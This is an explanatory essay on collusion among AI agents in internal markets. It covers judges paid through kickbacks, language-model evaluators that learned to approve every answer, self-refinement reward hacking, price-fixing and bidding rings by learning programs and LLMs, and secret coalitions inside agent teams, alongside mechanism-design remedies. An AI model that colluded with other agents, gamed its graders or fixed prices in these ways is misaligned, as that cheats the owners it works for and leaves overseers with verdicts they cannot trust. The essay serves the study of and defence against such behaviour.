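Suppose a judge can award a worker 10 units of the owner's money. The worker submits worthless work, the judge awards the 10 units anyway, and the worker gives the judge 2 of them. The table compares this with the same payments when the judge has to fund the award from its own money.

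| Whose money the judge awards | Worker | Judge | Owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | +8 | +2 | −10 | 0 |
| The judge's own | +8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

Money is conserved in both cases, but the judge loses by approving bad work only in the second. In the first, the worker and the judge together gain 10, and the kickback only determines how they split it. Unlike a ring of agents that only pay one another, this pair can draw on outside money that the judge controls, so conservation of money doesn't usefully limit how much they can take.

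A writer that loses money on worthless documents can stop buying them. The owner also loses money on bad work, but it can't tell that it should stop paying, because it receives the same favourable verdict as it would for good work.

Selecting agents by wealth makes this worse. If good work costs 3 in computing, an honest worker keeps 7 of the 10, while the cheat keeps 8. The corrupt judge also earns 2 more per case than an honest one. A system that copies its richest agents would therefore spread both kinds of dishonesty.

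### What a supervisor can hide

Economists have studied this problem in human organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an early version of a model Tirole published in 1986, analyses an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In its example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that they have arrived. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, but can forge evidence to understate the number.

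If the owner can see all payments between the supervisor and the worker, the owner can pay the supervisor a flat wage, which removes any reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the report is bad. But if the worker can secretly pay the supervisor, the two do best by sending whichever report brings in the most money and splitting the money. They will always report few faults, so the owner learns nothing from the report. In this example, the owner would do better not to hire a supervisor.

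The most a worker will pay as a bribe is what it gains from a good report. Suppose the worker earns 10 for an approved batch and nothing for one reported as faulty. It will pay up to 10 to get a faulty batch approved, and a supervisor on a flat wage gains from any bribe. To prevent this, the owner must pay the supervisor a bounty of at least 10 for each faulty batch it reports. The owner then pays at least 10 plus the supervisor's wage for every batch, good or bad, but the worker no longer profits from bad ones.

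The owner could reduce the bounty by paying the worker less. If an approved batch earned the worker 4, a bounty of 4 would be enough. But a worker that has to spend 5 to make a good batch would then have no reason to make one. Tirole concludes more generally that the threat of collusion can severely limit the incentives an organisation can use.

A bribe may also be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. If a fifth of it is lost, a bribe of 10 is worth only 8 to the supervisor, and a bounty of 8 is enough to match it. In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's model (*A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*), these losses depend partly on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is.

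A supervisor offered a bounty may also invent faults. It could collect 10 for condemning a good batch, or demand money from the worker for not condemning it. This is less of a danger when the owner can verify the evidence, such as a broken part, but a language model's opinion of an essay is much harder to verify.

Tirole points out that the supervisor becomes useful again if the owner can observe a result related to the true quality and base the supervisor's pay on it. A supervisor that doesn't mind risk could take on the whole profit or loss. The bucket brigade does something similar by making the checker buy the draft. A checker that pays 8 for a bad draft in return for a kickback of 2 loses 6. But the owner still has to recognise a right answer at the end. Otherwise, the checker would be no more reliable than the judge in the kickback case.

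A worker can also bribe the supervisor before the inspection, paying it not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to include such bribes and shows that the owner can ignore this possibility if inspections are likely to produce information cheaply.

Tirole expects most hidden transfers to be favours rather than money. As evidence of collusion, he cites studies by the French sociologist Crozier, who found that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. Agents in an internal market can trade favours too. The owner can read every balance and block payments from workers to judges, but two agents that take turns judging can still approve each other's worthless work. Each then collects 10 without any money passing between them.

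### Language models that grade one another

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained small language models on rewards that the models produced themselves, without any right answers from outside. For each problem, a solver proposes a solution, an evaluator looks for mistakes in it, and a scorer reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. A score of 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism is unhelpful or wrong. The rewards are:

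- solver: (score − 1) / 2
- evaluator: 1 minus the solver's reward
- scorer: 0, or −1 if it doesn't give the score in the required format

No one has to fund these rewards, which are numbers that determine what the models learn. But the solver's and evaluator's rewards always add up to 1, so a generous score cannot benefit both, and the scorer gains nothing either way.

Xue and colleagues also trained a version without the scorer. Evaluators judged each solution directly. The solver earned more when more evaluators approved, and the evaluators earned rewards for agreeing with one another. The average reward started at about 0.8 and rose towards the maximum of 1 as the evaluators learned to approve everything.

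In one example, the solver had to calculate the voltage across a copper strip in a magnetic field. It answered 0.95 volts, which repeats the number given for the field strength. The correct answer is about 16 millionths of a volt. One evaluator said it had found a calculation error, then repeated the same calculation and approved the answer, as did the other evaluator.

This counts as collusion even though no agent proposed it, because the agents raised their own rewards by making the grades useless to the owner. Evaluators could also agree by rejecting everything, but the solver would then get no reward. Since any agent can be chosen as solver or evaluator, agents get the most reward when evaluators approve everything, and an evaluator that rejected work the others approved would lose reward.

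Model judges can become stricter during training instead of more generous. This happened when Xue and colleagues kept the scorer but removed the evaluator, and rewards fell. The table shows average scores on seven tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. It includes MAPoRL, which trained debating agents with an outside program that checked their answers.

| Training | One answer | Most common of several answers |
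|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Full system, four agents | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| Full system, two agents | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Without the scorer | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Without the evaluator | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| MAPoRL, outside verifier | 55.2 | 58.2 |

Approving everything mainly made the rewards uninformative, since a model can't learn which solutions are better if they all earn 1. It did little damage to the models' ability to solve problems. The comparison also makes the full system look better than it should, because Xue and colleagues say they used two agents when testing the effect of removing parts, but they compare those versions with the full system of four. With two agents and no parts removed, the system beats the untrained model by only 0.3 and 0.9 points.

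Fixing the total reward does not make the scores accurate either. Xue and colleagues take the steady average reward of about 0.5 as a sign of stable training, but two agents whose rewards add up to 1 will average 0.5 however bad the scoring is. In their example of the full system, the task is to find the length of a copper wire, about 5,000 cm. The scorer gave the correct answer a 2, then gave a wrong answer of 4,840 cm a 3. The evaluator had criticised the wrong answer, but it had calculated the length as 2.38 cm.

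### One model as writer and judge

Scores can rise even when the judge has nothing to gain. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one language model as both writer and judge to revise 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave advice and scores out of 10, and the writer revised the essay. The model did not change during the experiment. Three human raters marked each version using the same criteria.

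With GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both scores kept improving only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and a judge based on the same model share blind spots, so the judge mistakes some of the writer's changes for improvements. But another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores also stopped being statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The model could therefore recognise the weak essays, and the blind spot seems to have come from the shared conversation as well as the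 shared model. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

Self-preference, in which a judge favours its own writing, would not alone explain the inflated essay scores, because the copy that read the essays without the conversation should have shown it too. Pan and colleagues cite one study that found limited evidence of self-preference in chat assistants. In another, model judges favoured model-written answers over human ones more than human raters did.

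The essays don't show collusion either, since neither the writer nor the judge received any reward. The evidence for collusion is much stronger in the version of CoMAS without a scorer, where the evaluators gained by agreeing and learned to approve more as training went on.

### Separating, rotating and checking judges

The easiest remedy is to show the judge only the finished draft, not the conversation that produced it. The essay experiment suggests that this could remove much of the inflation caused by a shared blind spot, but it would not stop a judge that gains from approving bad work.

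Training the judge separately, or using a different model, might also help. Xue and colleagues paired two different base models, and average scores improved in three of four settings. In the fourth, a multi-agent framework called AutoGen, the mixed pair did worse than two identical models on six of the seven tests and tied on the other, although the paper describes mixed pairs as consistently better. All these runs kept the scorer, so they don't show whether different models would approve everything without it. If the rewards still favoured agreement, different models would have the same reason to approve.

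An owner could also rotate the judges. Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Suppose a returned favour is worth 10 to a judge, and the expected fine for a false approval is 1. If the owner draws the next judge at random from four agents, the chance of a returned favour is worth 2.5, so the judge gains by approving falsely. With 20 agents it is worth only 0.5, so the judge does better by being honest. But if there is no penalty for false approvals, even a small chance of a returned favour makes them worthwhile. Rotation also fails when every judge has learned the same habit. CoMAS chooses an agent at random for each step, but without the scorer its evaluators still learned to approve everything.

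Outside labels, meaning verdicts from people or a trusted test, are the most direct check. They did not clearly produce better solvers in the CoMAS comparison, where MAPoRL, which uses them, scored slightly below the four-agent system, though the two methods also differ in other ways. But an owner needs outside labels to detect inflation at all. Pan and colleagues could tell the essays were getting worse only because they had paid people to read them.

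The owner can check only some of the verdicts if the fine for a false approval is large enough. In the kickback case, the worker can offer up to 10, so the judge's expected fine for a false approval must be at least 10. With a fine of 40, the owner would have to check one approval in four, and with a fine of 100, one in ten. If the judge has a balance of only 20, it cannot pay a larger fine, so the owner would have to check half of its approvals or fine the worker as well.

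These checks must also measure what the owner wants. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, included in *SpecBench* (2026), examined agents that repeatedly rewrite code using feedback from running it. The measured score improved but performance on the real task did not in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8 per cent of attempts to improve other algorithms. The feedback came from running the code, so the scores could rise without a dishonest judge.

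## How agents collude over bids and prices

A checker that buys drafts with its own money has less reason to approve bad ones than a judge that spends the owner's money. But buyers can still harm the owner by agreeing with each other to pay too little.

Suppose a searcher has found some documents and three writers want the right to work on them. The right is worth 10 to the first writer, 9 to the second and 4 to the third. In a second-price auction with honest bids, the first writer wins and pays 9. If the second writer agrees to stay out, the first still wins but pays only 4. Economists call bidders who make such an agreement a bidding ring.

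The ring raises the first writer's profit from 1 to 6. Under the credit-conserving rule, that gain comes from the searcher, which receives 4 instead of 9. If the search cost 6, the searcher loses 2 on documents worth 10 and will eventually go bankrupt. A worse searcher, whose documents were worth only 4 to any writer, could earn the same 4 from honest bidders. The ring therefore corrupts credit assignment too, because the searcher's income no longer reflects the quality of its work. Under the plain second-price rule, the searcher would still receive the top bid of 10, but the marketplace would have to add 6 instead of 1.

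### Why some rings hold and others break

The second writer cannot gain by breaking this agreement. To win, it would have to bid more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for something worth 9. It also gives up nothing by staying out, since it would have lost anyway, so any share of the first writer's extra profit leaves it better off.

In a first-price auction, the first writer would normally bid about 9, just enough to beat the second. With the ring in place, it bids just over 4. The second writer can now bid 5, win, and make a profit of 4. The ring will last only if the first writer can deter this by punishing the second. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that research on collusion has concentrated more on second-price auctions, and this instability helps explain why.

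The second-price ring is stable because its chosen winner bids its full value. If both members bid low instead, either can gain by bidding slightly more than the other. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, consider two bidders who each value an object at 1. If both bid 0.2 and a coin toss decides the winner, each makes an average of 0.4 per auction. If bids rise in steps of 0.05, a bidder who cheats by bidding 0.25 makes 0.8 in a second-price auction but 0.75 in a first-price one, where it pays its own bid. This kind of collusion is therefore slightly easier to sustain under first-price rules when everyone can see all the bids. When bidders see only who won and take turns winning, Banchio and Skrzypacz expect collusion to be easier under second-price rules.

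### How much patience collusion needs

When an agent can gain in the short run by cheating, collusion can last only if the agents meet repeatedly, notice cheating and punish it. Suppose n equal searchers sell identical documents and agree on a high price. Together they make a profit of Π per round, so each gets Π/n. A searcher that charges slightly less takes all the customers and makes almost Π that round, but the others then cut their prices to cost, and no searcher makes a profit again.

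Let δ be the searchers' patience, a number between 0 and 1 that states how much a profit in the next round counts compared with the same profit now. A searcher then compares:

- keeping the agreement: (Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [n(1 − δ)]
- cheating: Π now and nothing afterwards

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 1 / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

If the others take k rounds to notice, the cheater collects Π in each of those rounds and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

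| Sellers | Patience needed if the others notice after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A milder or shorter punishment would require more patience. The argument fails if the agents know which round is the last, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. Each agent then expects the others to cheat at the end, so it has no reason to avoid cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

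The condition shows when collusion can survive, not whether agents will reach it. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, cites the folk theorem from the theory of repeated games, which states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Those outcomes include the monopoly price, but also the competitive price and many prices in between.

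### Rivals that share a model, a memory or a log

Agents inside one system may find it easier to meet this condition than rival firms would. If they can all read the log of past bids, they notice cheating after one round, which lowers the patience that five sellers need from 0.93 to 0.80. If the searchers' shared notes also record which rival cut its price, a searcher that joins the market later could punish that rival too. Ghaemi argues that memory lets language models draw a general rule against cutting prices from past price wars, though he does not measure how much difference this makes.

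Sharing the same model could have a stronger effect. Suppose two writers run on the same language model with the same instructions and information, and with no randomness in their output. They will always make the same bid, so neither can outbid the other. If each writer knows this, its only choice is between both bidding 2 and both bidding 9, and 2 is better for them. They need no punishment to keep the price down. In practice, language models usually choose their words partly at random, and agents often have different instructions, so their bids would match less exactly.

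Other features of an internal market work against collusion. An agent that may soon be deleted has less reason to care about future rounds. If the system has a 30 per cent chance of deleting each agent every round, patience can be at most 0.7, which is enough to sustain collusion among three sellers but not four. Copying rich agents increases the number of sellers, so a successful ring could grow until it breaks up. The bidders that Chang and colleagues trained cared only about the current sale, so their patience was zero. In the market of Qi and colleagues, newcomers automatically bid slightly more than the highest existing bid, which would push up any price that a ring had lowered.

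### What simple learning programs settle on

The best-known experiments on whether programs learn to collude by themselves use Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run payoff of each action it can take. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, then adjusts the estimate for the action it took based on the result.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let learning programs set prices for competing firms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the programs, given enough time, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues also note that many people doubted this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed long and costly training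 and competitors could easily exploit them.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, in which two Q-learning programs bid for an object worth 1 to each bidder. Under second-price rules, the programs learned to bid at the competitive level, just below 1. Under first-price rules, their bids averaged 0.24.

The difference comes from what happens after one program tries a higher bid. Suppose both have been bidding 0.2 and one jumps to 0.6. The other starts losing and tries different bids. In a first-price auction, the winner can save money by bidding less, so it drops back towards the lowest bid that still wins, and both often end up bidding low again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no reason to bid less.

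In a chain of sales, this would leave the first agents almost nothing. If the owner pays 10 for an answer and each buyer pays 24 per cent of what its purchase is worth, the checker pays the writer 2.4 for the draft, and the writer pays the searcher about 0.6 for the documents, out of which the searcher would have to cover its costs.

When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the bidding programs the lowest bid that would have won each auction, bids in first-price auctions rose to the competitive level. The programs could calculate what every other bid would have earned, so they stopped overestimating the return from low bids. They kept no record of a rival's past bids on which to base a punishment, so they could use the information only to improve their estimates. The result therefore need not conflict with the idea that open records help agents collude. Adding a third bidder also raised prices, but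 it didn't eliminate the problem of low bids.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Prices can also be wrong because programs misjudge the market. Suppose two searchers both charge 5 and then both happen to try 6 in the same round. Neither loses buyers to the other, so each concludes that it would lose little by charging more. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites research in which such coincidences and a mistaken model of demand led to high prices without any strategy. It also objects that the evidence against first-price auctions comes entirely from Q-learning, while the bidding programs on major advertising platforms mostly solve the different problem of spreading a fixed budget over many auctions.

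A program that has merely misjudged demand has no reason to retaliate against a price cut, so the retaliation by Calvano and colleagues' programs is good evidence that they were colluding. This test doesn't work for Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, where the low bids came from the way the programs learn. Collusion in the broad sense used for internal markets covers both cases, since the bidders gain at the seller's expense either way. But a finding that depends on how one type of program learns may not apply to agents built differently.

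### Two refineries that stopped paying for permits

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) shows more clearly how a learned agreement works. It simulates two oil refineries that need permits to pollute. Each makes 20 cents of profit per litre of fuel before paying for permits, but one pollutes twice as much as the other for the same output. Second-price auctions sell 15,000 permits a day in five lots of 3,000.

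Ng and colleagues first had each refinery bid the full profit it could make from each lot. They then replaced both bidders with Q-learning programs that could see only how many permits each refinery held, and changed only the reward between runs.

| Bidding method | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| Full value of each lot | about $750 |
| Q-learning, rewarded for own profit | about $100 |
| Q-learning, rewarded for joint profit | $0 |
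| Q-learning, rewarded for own profit and penalised for the rival's | about $550 |

The programs with a joint reward learned to take turns. Both bid zero for the first lot, and the auction picked a winner at random. The winner then bid zero for the second lot so that the other refinery could have it for nothing. After that, the dirtier refinery took the third lot and the cleaner one took the last two. The cleaner refinery ended up with 9,000 permits and the dirtier one with 6,000, as they had when they bid full value. Fuel output was also the same, but the seller received nothing instead of $11.2 million.

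In an internal market, the writers could similarly keep doing the same work for a while after a ring stopped paying the searcher. The owner would see no drop in quality until the searcher went bankrupt.

But these programs colluded because their reward was joint profit, so the run does not show that self-interested agents would collude. An owner could create such a reward by accident, for example by paying writers a bonus based on their combined profit.

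The run with separate rewards is harder to interpret. A refinery that plans ahead will bid less than full value for an early lot even without collusion, because whoever wins that lot will want the later ones less. Working backwards from the last lot, as in the Bellman calculation, gives a competitive price of a little over $200 per permit. Planning ahead could therefore explain most of the fall from $750. The remaining drop to $100 could be due to collusion or incomplete learning. Ng and colleagues did not test how the programs responded to a higher bid.

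### Language models that fear a price war

Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would collude without the long training that Q-learning needs. Two copies of GPT-4 (a 2023 model) each set prices for one of two competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy received its costs, up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was also a program. The models could communicate only through prices.

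Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One repeated that the model should not undermine profit, and the other included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the version that stressed profit led to higher prices and profits close to a monopoly's. They report the same main result with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and similar behaviour in first-price auctions.

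To see why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues looked at the models' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those expressed a wish to avoid one. They then returned to early points in the runs, replaced part of the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set the price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly's profit margin. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, although the effect is small and each replacement also erased part of the original notes.

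The models retaliated against price cuts, but weakly. Under the instructions that stressed profit, when one firm's price was 1 lower, the other's price in the next period was about 0.10 lower on average. Under the other instructions, it was only about 0.02 lower. A firm probably gains from cutting its price if its rival cuts by only a tenth as much, so actual punishment seems too mild to explain the high prices. The models may have kept prices high because they predicted a price war that their rival would not have started.

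The customers in this experiment follow a fixed formula and never run out of money. But in an internal market, writers that paid too much for documents would go bankrupt, and the searchers would lose their buyers.

Models can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply and ended up splitting the products between them without being told to. Two writers could similarly divide questions by subject. A searcher with medical documents would then get bids from only one of them, a monopsony, even though the owner had paid for two writers.

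### Traders with a chat channel

Agents in an internal market can often send one another messages. Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* simulated a market in which language models played three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. Each model's goal was to maximise its total profit. The models could send public or private messages, but their instructions didn't suggest what to write and allowed them to say nothing.

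Sellers often used the channel to agree on minimum prices or take turns winning. One proposed, "This round: you set 71, I set 70 → I win." The model o3 read the records and rated how illegal each trader's conduct was, from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. All these models are now old, and o3 was also one of the traders it rated.

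When Mazur blocked messages between traders on the same side, some sellers made arrangements with buyers. In one case, the seller asked for 40 and the buyer bid 64, which ensured that the market matched them at the midpoint of 52. A searcher and a writer could use the same method to shut out a better searcher. But a buyer and a seller who agree on a price may just be bargaining, so some of these high scores may not reflect harm.

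The simulation shows that models readily propose price-fixing when they can message each other. It is weaker evidence about the damage, because the scores depend on one model's reading of the records and Mazur does not compare prices with those in a market without messages. The instructions may also have encouraged the behaviour, since they described each model as only an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks.

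### Coalitions in a team with one goal

The setting closest to a single system with one owner involves no money. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language models that share a goal, such as dividing software tasks, scheduling hospital patients or arranging meetings. They tested whether two members of a team would form a coalition and put their own interests first.

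They measure this through regret. An agent's regret is the highest reward it could have received by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it did receive. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. For example:

| Agent | Reward | Best possible, given the others' choices | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition member A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
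| Coalition member B | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Outsider C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Outsider D | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The members' average regret is 0.5 and the outsiders' is 2.5, so the coalition's advantage is 2. A gap like this can also arise by chance, so Nakamura and colleagues compared teams with and without a private channel between two members. They separately measured the harm to the owner as the drop in the whole team's score.

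In the main test, two randomly chosen agents in each team had a private channel but were not told to collude. The test covered 19 models, with ten random set-ups each. A judge model rated the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero.

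Nakamura and colleagues also report that the advantage rose in 57.89 per cent of the models, or 11 of the 19, which is about what coin tosses would produce. They then ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times and found a significant increase of 2.18, but they had picked that model because it had already shown a large effect.

Even the higher ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues print an example of private talk between agents that were not told to collude. In it, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the other take a different one to avoid duplicating work. On one of the judge's scales, a rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

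When the instructions told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models showed a positive change in advantage, and 15 showed a rise of at least 1 in the judge's rating. Agents that planned to collude did not always succeed. In one test with the model Kimi-K2, the colluders gained little even when they chose their tasks first, which means they passed over better options. In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

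These teams made only one set of decisions, so their members had no later chance to punish a cheat or return a favour. They also had no balances to increase. If two writers in an internal market were the only buyers of a searcher's documents, they would have as much control over the searcher as the supplies agent had over the hospital, and they would meet again at the next auction.

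## What mechanism design can and cannot prevent

The owner of an internal market can try to write its rules so that agents don't gain by lying or colluding. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Ng and colleagues define a mechanism as a pair of rules, one that picks an outcome based on the values agents report and one that sets what each agent pays. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no agent can gain by misreporting its own value, whatever the others report. It is individually rational if an honest agent never loses by taking part.

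Both conditions apply to one agent at a time. In a coalition-proof mechanism, no group of agents can gain by misreporting together. This is harder to achieve if the agents can pay one another, because misreporting then only has to raise the group's total payoff, and the members who gain can compensate any who lose.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to several items and to agents that want packages of them. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent for what its presence costs the others:

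payment by agent i = (best total the others could get if i were absent) − (what the others get in the chosen allocation)

An agent's gain, which is its own value for the outcome minus this payment, equals the outcome's total value to all the agents minus the best total the others could get without that agent. The agent can't influence that best total, and the VCG rule already maximises the outcome's total value if the agent reports its true value. Ausubel and Milgrom use this argument in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* to prove that an honest report is always best.

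They also show, using radio licences, how two losing bidders can defeat the rule. The same can happen with computing resources. Suppose an owner auctions two processors. A planner needs both and values the pair at 10. A searcher and a writer each need only one and value it at 2.

| Planner's bid for both | Searcher's bid for one | Writer's bid for one | Winners | Payments | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
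| 10 | 2 | 2 | Planner | Planner 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | Searcher and writer | Searcher 8, writer 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Searcher and writer | Nothing | 4 |

With honest bids, the planner wins and pays 4, the value the other two would have got without it. If only the searcher overbids, it pays 8 for something worth 2. But if the searcher and the writer both overbid, neither appears to reduce what the others get. Without the searcher, the best reported total would be 10, and with it, the writer's reported value is still 10. Both therefore pay nothing, and the value of the outcome falls from 10 to 4. The arrangement holds without side payments or threats of punishment because neither gains by returning to an honest bid.

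A single agent can do the same by bidding under two names. Auctions that rule this out can be very inefficient. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any package auction that is safe against false names can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value when it sells m items. That is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine. In an internal market the owner issues the names, which should make false ones rare. But agents can still have a stake in one another. In Baum and Durdanovic's market, a parent took a tenth of its offspring's later profits, so the two were partly a single bidder.

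Ausubel and Milgrom trace these failures to the planner's need for both processors. If the planner valued each processor separately at 5, the searcher and the writer would each pay 5 after bidding 10, and lose 3. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one never makes it want less of another. When items are substitutes for every bidder, losing bidders can't gain by colluding, and no bidder can gain by using false names. But if even one bidder needs a package, the failures can return for some values of the other bids. Programs often need packages, such as a processor together with enough memory.

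*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that an agent can't gain by bidding under false names if each extra item is worth less than the last to all the other agents combined. It also shows that a group can fail this condition even when every agent in it meets the condition separately, so an owner couldn't rely on checking agents one by one. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) proves that, under a comparable condition on costs, sellers that would lose with honest bids can't gain by colluding.

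These conditions do not stop a winner from arranging for its rivals to stay out, as in a simple bidding ring. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) examines a case in which colluders under VCG never win more items than they would by bidding honestly. They bid either their true value or nothing, which can only lower the total value and the seller's income. The loss in value is large only when the coalition is large. In an internal market, two or three agents can be all the bidders for a job, so this limit may offer little protection.

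Ausubel and Milgrom report a 1979 theorem that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism in which bidding honestly is always the best strategy, the outcome is always efficient and losers pay nothing. To avoid these weaknesses, the owner therefore has to give up one of those properties.

VCG also conflicts with conservation of money when agents both buy and sell, because it needs a subsidy, as Vickrey pointed out in 1961. Suppose documents cost a searcher 6 to find and are worth 9 to a writer. To keep both honest, the marketplace charges the writer the searcher's stated cost of 6 and pays the searcher the writer's stated value of 9. The owner supplies the missing 3. If the writer claims the documents are worth 90, it still pays 6, but the searcher receives 90 and the owner loses 84. The searcher could easily give the writer a share of that money. Under the bucket brigade, the searcher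 could receive 90 only if the writer paid it.

### Why teams that share everything work too little

Honest bids do not guarantee effort. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied agents that produce something together when nobody can tell how much each one contributed. In the version of the problem in Border (2004), *Moral hazard in teams*, the team can see only its total output, and pay can depend only on that output.

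Suppose two agents, a searcher and a writer, work on an answer at the same time. The answer's value is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs an agent e²/2. The surplus, which is the value minus the costs, is highest when each makes an effort of 1, because any further effort would cost more than it adds. The value is then 2, the costs total 1 and the surplus is 1. If the agents split the value equally, each receives only half of what its effort adds, so each stops at an effort of 1/2. The value falls to 1, the costs to 0.25 and the surplus to 0.75.

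The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten agents with equal shares would each choose an effort of 0.1, producing a surplus of 0.95, compared with 5 at full effort.

No other way of dividing the output solves the problem. Suppose both agents exert effort of 1. If one cut its effort to 0.5, it would save 0.375 in costs, and output would fall by 0.5. To deter this, its pay must fall by at least 0.375. But the owner can't tell which agent cut back, so the pay of both must fall by at least that much, or 0.75 in all. If the agents always share the whole output (budget balance), their total pay falls by only 0.5, which is too little to keep both at full effort.

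Holmstrom's solution adds an outsider who can keep part of the output. Suppose each agent receives the total output minus 1. When output is 2, each gets 1 and nothing is left over. When output is 1.5, each gets 0.5 and the outsider keeps the other 0.5. Each agent loses the full amount of any shortfall, so an effort of 1 is its best choice whatever the other does.

But the outsider gains when the team does badly. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this can undermine the scheme's credibility, and that it helps explain why organisations more often supervise people directly. In the example, the outsider could offer the searcher 0.6 to do nothing. The searcher normally earns 1 and spends 0.5 on effort, so the bribe leaves it 0.1 better off. Output falls to 1, and the outsider keeps all of it, making a profit of 0.4 after the bribe. The writer still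 works but receives nothing, so it loses 0.5.

This problem is easier to avoid in software because the outsider can be the house account. The owner wants good answers and gains nothing from confiscated credits, so it has no reason to offer bribes. The risk returns if the owner lets a self-interested agent, such as a manager paid from leftover funds, keep those credits.

Sending forfeits to the house breaks budget balance but still conserves money, since no agent creates any. Baum's conditions require only conservation, so they allow this solution. His machine also avoids the problem by selling the whole task to one agent at a time. A searcher that improves its documents can then collect the full increase in their price, as long as buyers can recognise the improvement. The theorem applies when agents work together and only the final result is visible.

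*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) mentions repeated play as another standard solution. Agents that expect to work together again can reward effort with bonuses and stop paying an agent that slacks. This cooperation depends on patience and memory, as does sustaining a price agreement, so an owner who removes those traits to prevent collusion may also lose useful cooperation.

### What coalitions know about each other

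Whether any mechanism can withstand secret contracts between agents depends on what the colluding agents know and whether they can exchange money.

*On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) shows that some coalition can always manipulate a truthful mechanism of the VCG type if its members share their information and can pay one another, which is the case most favourable to colluders. Each agent's payment depends on what the others report, so a member can change its own report to lower a partner's payment and take a share of the saving.

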